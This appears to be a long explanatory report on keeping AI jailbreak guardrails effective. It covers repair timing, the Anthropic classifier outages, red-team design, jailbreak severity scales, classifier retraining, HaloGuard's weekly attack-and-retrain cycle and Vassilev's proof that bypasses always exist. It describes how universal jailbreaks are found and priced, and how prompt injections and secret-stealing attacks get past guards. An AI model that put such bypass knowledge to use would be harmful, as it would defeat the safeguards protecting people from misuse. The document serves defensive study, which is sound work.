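A repair can stop an attacker only if it arrives before they have the last answer they need. The time available starts when the jailbreak first works, which may be well before the developer learns about it. Suppose a company takes three days to notice a jailbreak and one more day to patch it. An attacker using it from the start, at up to 10 requests a day, would get the following:

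| What the attacker needs | Time needed with the jailbreak | Answers obtained before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers over the course of a project | 10 days | 40 of 100 |
| Five answers | Half a day | All five |
| One bank-impersonation message from Marlow | Minutes | The message |

The patch interrupts the first attacker but not the other two. Even if the company had noticed the jailbreak immediately and patched it within 24 hours, Marlow's attacker would already have had the message. For harms like these, a developer has to block the first attempt or keep the capability from the public.

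Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker needs the assistant over days or weeks, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. Anthropic similarly expects that novices seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

However, a long project doesn't necessarily require long access to the assistant. Someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out over several months, and patching the jailbreak the next day would not stop them. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility in February 2026 but thought that attackers with months to spend would benefit far more from repeated advice. This is plausible for laboratory work, where a novice has to ask new questions when an experiment fails, but less so for tasks where a saved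 answer is enough.

Real repair times also vary. In 2025, Anthropic could create a new classifier in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but putting it into production could take days. It expected to fix many problems within 1–10 days, and attacks that required a new kind of defence within weeks or months. In a test on red-team prompts, retraining on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

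Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. If the attacker who needs 10 days of access could work only on those days, the project would take 50 to 100 days. If attackers persist for 30 days on average, about 19% would last 50 days and 4% would last 100. Someone who needs only five answers would just have to wait for the next jailbreak.

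As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for the upgraded classifiers it introduced in May 2025. This was better than it had predicted, although it could not tell whether its investigators were missing jailbreaks shared privately. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the universal jailbreaks it learned about through its bounty and outside red-teamers. The risk from these depends on whether anyone else had found them first.

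Noticing a failure can take much longer than fixing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the blocking classifiers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting also disabled logging, so the system meant to reveal misuse had no record of these conversations. A later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

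In a separate incident, contractors used a flaw to get unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Publishing only the 90-minute repair time would leave out the weeks of exposure before it.

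The example safety case barely covers this kind of failure. Its argument that safeguards will stay in place relies on the developer's procedures and on there being no outsiders likely to be willing and able to remove them. Anthropic's classifiers were off because of an internal setting, so a developer using this argument should also show that it regularly checks whether the safeguards are running on every route to the model.

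### Whether the test represents real attackers

The test requests have to resemble what attackers would ask, which is difficult when there are many ways to cause the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest covering every stage of an attacker's project and hiding the requests from the team that builds the safeguards. If there are too many routes to cover, the developer can choose harmful tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If the red team fails at those tasks, that suggests harder ones are also out of reach.

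The time needed to find a jailbreak for one kind of harm doesn't carry over to others. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that tested only biology could therefore greatly overestimate how long it takes to find a jailbreak for fraud.

Red-teamers also have to be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. The paper recommends hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them well for success and excluding anyone who would profit from the product's release. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker has to follow the order of the project. These choices should make the measured delay shorter than the delay a typical novice would face.

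Automated attacks make it harder to guarantee that guardrails are strong enough and repaired fast enough. In October 2026, Anthropic compared its own automated red-teaming system with human submissions to its bounties for biological weapons classifiers. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

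A novice probably can't build a system like Anthropic's, but might eventually be able to buy or download one. Clymer and colleagues say red-teamers should be able to use any resource available to novices, including other AI models. A developer following that advice would have to repeat the test whenever attackers got better tools, even if its own system had not changed.

### The numbers that experts have to guess

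Red-teaming can estimate E(r), but most of the other numbers come from expert judgement or capability tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the help models give with a complete biological weapons project as low, uncertain, and not steadily increasing across model generations. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out either a slight decrease or a large increase in novices' success. p_pre is therefore uncertain even before the developer considers the safeguards.

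Estimating the risk that would exist without the assistant is also difficult because attackers may have other assistants to choose from. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of common jailbreak techniques in July. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not try methods that adapt to a model's responses.

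A new assistant with weak guardrails might add little risk if attackers could switch to a poorly guarded rival with similar abilities. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could call its own contribution small while the total risk grew. In its 2025 report, Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring added harm against the kinds of tools attackers had in 2023. Developers should state in their safety cases which comparison they use, because the choice could decide whether the assistant passes.

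The uplift model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant changes only time. But AI might encourage more people to try, or help them cause more damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates AI's effects on the volume, targets and effectiveness of attacks separately. Separating these effects makes disagreements easier to locate but gives experts more numbers to estimate. The paper also compares estimates from people with estimates from language models.

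Developers may also lack a numerical limit to compare with the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for using "material uplift" as its threshold without defining how much uplift is material. Without a number set beforehand, the developer could calculate the risk and then decide that whatever it found was acceptable.

Anthropic chose a mostly qualitative standard in 2025 because it thought the risk could not be quantified from solid real-world statistics. It tried to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple and its inputs highly uncertain, but argue that an uncertain model is usually more useful than none. They recommend cautious assumptions, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

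The risk model is more reliable for comparing two versions of the guardrails than for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. In the worked example, adding 60 days cuts the number of successful attacks made with the assistant by about 86%, whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000. So a developer can judge the improvement without knowing how many attackers there are, though it still has to estimate how long they would persist. But with 2,000 attempts, the guarded assistant would add about 9 successes a year, far above the limit of 0.1.

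## Deciding what to retest after a change

After a change, a developer has to repeat every test whose result the change could have affected. Most guardrail changes require repeating only some of the tests. For example, if the company behind Marlow, the hypothetical writing assistant, replaces its exchange classifier, Marlow's capability scores remain valid because testers measured them with the classifiers off.

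| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter threshold | False positives; the share of requests that reach the fallback model; attacks that the fallback now answers | Tests of the unguarded model and of other guardrails; the old miss rate, as an upper limit |
| Looser threshold | Misses; attacks on the complete system, including those that used to fail | Tests of the unguarded model and of other guardrails; the old false-positive rate, as an upper limit |
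| New classifier | Its misses and false positives; attacks on the complete system | Tests of the unguarded model and of other guardrails |
| New policy text | Errors of every classifier that reads the policy, under the old rules as well as the new ones; attacks on the complete system | Tests of the unguarded model and of classifiers that don't read the policy |
| New system prompt | The model's answers and refusals; probes; the complete system | Tests without a system prompt; tests of classifiers that read only the user's text |
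| New fallback model | The fallback's capability, refusals and guardrails; attacks on the complete system | Tests of the main model and its guardrails |
| New tools | Capability; prompt injection; classifiers on the text that the tools bring in | Tasks that the model could already do without the tools |
| New weights | Capability, refusals, probes and the complete system | Tests of unchanged text-only classifiers on saved examples; tests of identity checks |
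| Newly published jailbreak | Attacks of that kind on each layer and on the complete system; estimates of how long an attack takes | Capability scores; false-positive rates |

A threshold change is the easiest to retest if the developer has saved the classifier's scores. But a tighter threshold can weaken the complete system even if the classifier misses fewer attacks, because it sends more requests to the fallback model. In Anthropic's coding tests, every successful prompt injection against Fable 5.1 occurred when its fallback, Opus 4.8, was handling the request.

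New tools can make a low capability score out of date even if the weights stay the same. With web search, Marlow could add a bank's current phone number and branch addresses to a fraudulent message. In 2024, AISI suggested retesting a system when its developer adds tools, fine-tunes the model for a particular field or lets it read longer texts.

Most guard models read only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at a time, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a downloadable input classifier. If the main model's limit grows and the guard's does not, the guard may check only part of a conversation. The guard's developer can split the text into overlapping pieces and check each one, but this requires running the guard several times.

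New weights require retesting nearly everything, because the model's capabilities, its refusals and the activations that probes read all depend on the weights. An unchanged exchange classifier will give the same results on saved exchanges, but the developer should also test it on exchanges containing the new model's answers.

Earlier estimates of how long an attack takes may no longer hold after a new jailbreak is published, because attackers know more even though the system hasn't changed.

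Developers can automate some of these decisions. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the software company 1Password, recommends automatically running a fixed set of attacks after any change to a model, prompt or AI agent. A jailbreak that someone else publishes won't trigger these tests, so staff have to watch for those.

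### Repairing one jailbreak

Suppose a user discovers that Marlow writes messages impersonating a bank when someone presents the request as staff training. The company can't repair the flaw unless the user has a way to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025. The report included redacted evidence of step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

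Marlow's engineers confirm the report by repeating the attack on the same configuration. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that attack success rates vary between sessions and may not be reproducible, so one failed attempt doesn't disprove a report. Here, the attack works in 12 of 20 runs. The engineers then grade its severity to help decide how urgent the repair is and whether to tighten a threshold in the meantime.

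To fix the problem, they have a language model write variations of the attack, then retrain the exchange classifier on them. They also need closely matched harmless examples, such as genuine fraud-awareness training. Lenin and colleagues saw the effect of unmatched examples while developing their output classifier, HaloGuard 2.0. When they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones, the false-positive rate halved, but the detection rate fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

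The engineers test the new classifier on variations they kept out of training. Ideally, a different person or model writes these, because a classifier can learn the style of its training examples. In an early set of HaloGuard 2.0 training data, the safe answers came from different models than the unsafe ones. After training on it, the classifier judged 88% of matched pairs correctly, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the difference in style between the safe and unsafe answers.

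Marlow's results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Test of the exchange classifier | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of the reported attack | 12 got through | 0 got through |
| 300 unseen variations | 160 got through | 0 got through |
| 2,000 older attacks that version 7 blocks | 0 got through | 14 got through |
| 100,000 harmless exchanges | 50 blocked | 90 blocked |

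Version 8 may still let some unseen variations through, even though none succeeded in testing. By the same reasoning as in Marlow's scope, n independent failed attempts in a row show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 1% for 300 attempts. This bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

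This calculation fails if the variations aren't independent. Suppose a model produced them by rewording each of 10 ideas 30 times, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The engineers have then tested only 10 separate cases, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. Even with 300 independent variations, the limit applies only to attacks of that kind and not, for example, to a request disguised as fiction.

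Replaying older attacks is a form of regression testing, which checks whether a repair has broken something that used to work. Version 8 fails this test because 14 old attacks now get through, so the engineers have to retrain it. HaloGuard 2.0 had a similar problem in an earlier round of development, when fine-tuning on corrective examples alone lowered its average F1 from 72.8 to 69.1. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned classifiers recovered the loss and kept most of the correction. But the released version still missed 30.1% of harmful answers in one benchmark, up from 28.7%, although its overall average was much higher. Developers should therefore compare versions on each kind of attack separately.

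Version 8 blocks 0.09% of harmless exchanges, up from 0.05% but still well below the 0.5% limit in Marlow's scope. But if each weekly repair added 0.01 percentage points, the false-positive rate would go from 0.05% to the limit in 45 weeks, although no single repair would have looked harmful. Engineers can catch this by comparing each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

Once a version passes these tests, the engineers run it on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. If the jailbreak is severe, the company can keep a stricter threshold on the old classifier during the trial. After release, the engineers record the new version, its threshold and the release date, and mark the earlier results that no longer apply. The company can use this record to help work out whether it is legally required to report the change.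 The engineers keep version 7 in case they need to restore it.

### Grading a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It hoped that developers and governments could use the scale to discuss severity in the same terms. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
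|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools already do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost immediately |
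| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0 under this calculation.

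A jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve, because assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today it would be rated CJS-0, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity can also rise without any change to the system, because publishing a confidential technique raises its discoverability score.

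Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it if the developer has no near-term fix, for example because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model. They can also raise it if an output is exceptionally dangerous or if several open flaws are worse in combination.

The rule about near-term fixes makes sense because a slow repair gives attackers more time. Under this rule, a jailbreak that a new classifier can stop may rate lower than one that is equally useful to attackers but requires new model weights to fix. But if developers estimate their own repair times, an optimistic estimate could make a rating too low.

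The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits the effect of the other scores. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, but through ordinary security procedures. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

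Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticises Anthropic's draft for leaving out where the model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. It compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the basic scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

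Others object that companies would be grading their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity. They want public grading rules, appeals to independent experts and, eventually, an outside organisation to receive and grade reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has relevant experience and an interest in the outcome. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's influence. The forum's framework spreads that influence more widely but keeps it within the industry. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

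The June dispute over Fable 5 shows why it matters who grades a jailbreak. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results, so the jailbreak would probably have scored little or no capability gain on the draft scale. The government evidently considered it more serious.

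Marlow's company would need its own scale, because these two cover only cyberattacks. It should also change the rule on capability gain. Many poorly guarded chatbots can write a message impersonating a bank, so under the existing rule almost every Marlow jailbreak would receive the lowest rating, even if criminals were using it every day.

### HaloGuard's weekly cycle

Astroware AI, which makes HaloGuard, describes a weekly repair cycle. For four days, outside red-teamers attack an AI agent protected by HaloGuard. The guard stays fixed during the attacks, so all the results apply to one configuration. Over the next three days, the developers select the successful attacks and retrain the guard on them.

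A language model grades whether each attack succeeded fully, partly or not at all. When an attack tries to steal a secret, such as a password, that the developers planted in the agent's environment, software checks for an exact match instead, because an attacker could persuade a language model to accept an invented secret. The developers filter out near-duplicates and pay more for better and more original attacks. Submissions must be in English, although they may use codes or altered spelling, so the cycle does not test most of the 46 languages in HaloGuard 1.0's training data.

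When Lenin and colleagues added the output guard, they needed a rule for deciding which guard to retrain on a given attack. If the request was harmful under HaloGuard's written rules, the attack becomes training data for the input guard. If the request was acceptable, or harmful in a way the input guard could not have recognised, the attack goes to the output guard. A person then marks where the answer becomes harmful and pairs that answer with a safe one to the same request.

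Assigning each successful attack to a single guard makes it clear what to repair, but it can discard useful evidence. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both the input guard and the output guard. When a plainly harmful request gets a harmful answer, the input guard should have blocked the request, and the output guard should have blocked the answer. Assigning that attack only to the input guard leaves the output guard's mistake uncorrected. Developers could instead record both misses and retrain both guards.

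Neither HaloGuard report measures how much the weekly cycle improves the guards, and *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves that to future work. The published gains for HaloGuard 2.0 come from a separate round of corrective training, which raised its average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6, cut its miss rate from 30.2% to 19.5%, and cut its false-positive rate from 23.0% to 14.3%.

The guard may have improved less on unfamiliar attacks than on these six benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues designed the corrective data after studying the guard's mistakes on several sets of examples, including the benchmarks. They removed copies and near-copies of the test examples, but the training still targeted the kinds of mistakes the guard had made on the benchmarks. They also chose the guard's thresholds on the benchmarks. This made little difference, since F1 was 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on half of each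 benchmark and tested on the other half. But that check did not remove the benchmarks' influence on the training data.

The corrective training took 62 minutes on two processors, so a similar run would fit into a three-day window. Selecting attacks, labelling them and writing matched examples probably take much longer.

### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that this kind of repair can never be complete because, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. Vassilev's paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), published in the peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

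The first version of the proof assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Vassilev represents a guardrail as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it. The argument then has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many harmful prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many harmful prompts are therefore too complex for any such program to output.
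3. Suppose the checker could confirm this for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, and output the first prompt that the checker confirmed as too complex.
4. For large n, this search program would itself be shorter than n bits. If n is a million, storing n takes only about 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. A short program would then have output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction.

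The checker therefore can't confirm some true statements about the length of the programs that could output a harmful prompt. These statements don't concern whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a request without proving anything about program length. For example, a filter that blocks everything has no bypass, even though the theorem applies to its checker too.

Vassilev's conclusion that every useful guardrail has a bypass also requires assuming that some harmful requests will always look like the harmless ones that the guardrail has to allow. Vassilev supports this assumption informally, arguing that language is endlessly ambiguous while the number of rules is finite. A question about how people break banks' encryption, for instance, could come from a historian, a student or a criminal. The argument is plausible, and AISI's discovery of universal jailbreaks in every system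 it tested supports it, but the assumption doesn't follow from the theorem.

The second version of the proof covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect filter. Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to check so many prompts and assumes that a real policy has far fewer rules. These practical limits are good reasons to expect gaps, but they don't make a perfect filter logically impossible.

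The formal argument supports weaker claims than NIST and Resilient Cyber have made about it. In announcing the proof, NIST wrote that some prompt will always make an AI system ignore its rules, and that attackers only have to find it. Resilient Cyber tells security staff that NIST has proved mathematically that jailbreaks are permanent. The proof's conclusion also applies only to systems that contain the harmful information, since no prompt can extract help that a model is unable to give. Capability tests therefore remain useful even if every guardrail has a bypass.

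Even if a bypass always exists, it may be very expensive to find, and the cost varies between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but above $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the search found none. Other methods may be cheaper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

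Vassilev draws a similar practical conclusion. The proof contains no method for finding a bypass, and each update may stop prompts that worked before. He recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to Help Net Security, he wants new exploits to cost more than attackers can afford.

### The cost of continuous testing

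Developers can't repeat every test after every update. The red-teaming by Cunningham and colleagues took more than 1,700 hours. Repeating it every week would require more than 42 people working full-time, and they would have to start again before anyone had studied their findings in detail.

In 2024, AISI ran automated tests first, which took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reports. If the results were surprising, it moved on to tests with more manual work, which took another one to two weeks, and then to expert red-teaming, which could take several weeks. This saves effort, but it relies on the automated tests to detect problems. AISI had not yet established how often they would miss one that the more intensive tests would find.

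Frequent testing can also make a guardrail look stronger than it is. Suppose Marlow's engineers train 20 versions of a classifier, each of which lets through 1% of the variations of an attack. Any one version has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 test variations by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 63%, if their results are independent. If the engineers release that version because of its perfect score, it will still let through 1% of variations. They can avoid being misled by using one set of attacks to choose a version and another set, used only once, to confirm the result.

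A fixed set of attacks also encourages developers to fix the guardrail's weaknesses to those particular attacks. They add each successful attack to the training data, and the score improves even if attackers have moved on to something else. HaloGuard pays extra for original attacks, which is a sensible response, but without published results it is unclear how well this works. Replaying thousands of saved attacks takes only minutes of computing time, so developers can do it after every change and have their red-teamers work on attacks nobody has tried before.
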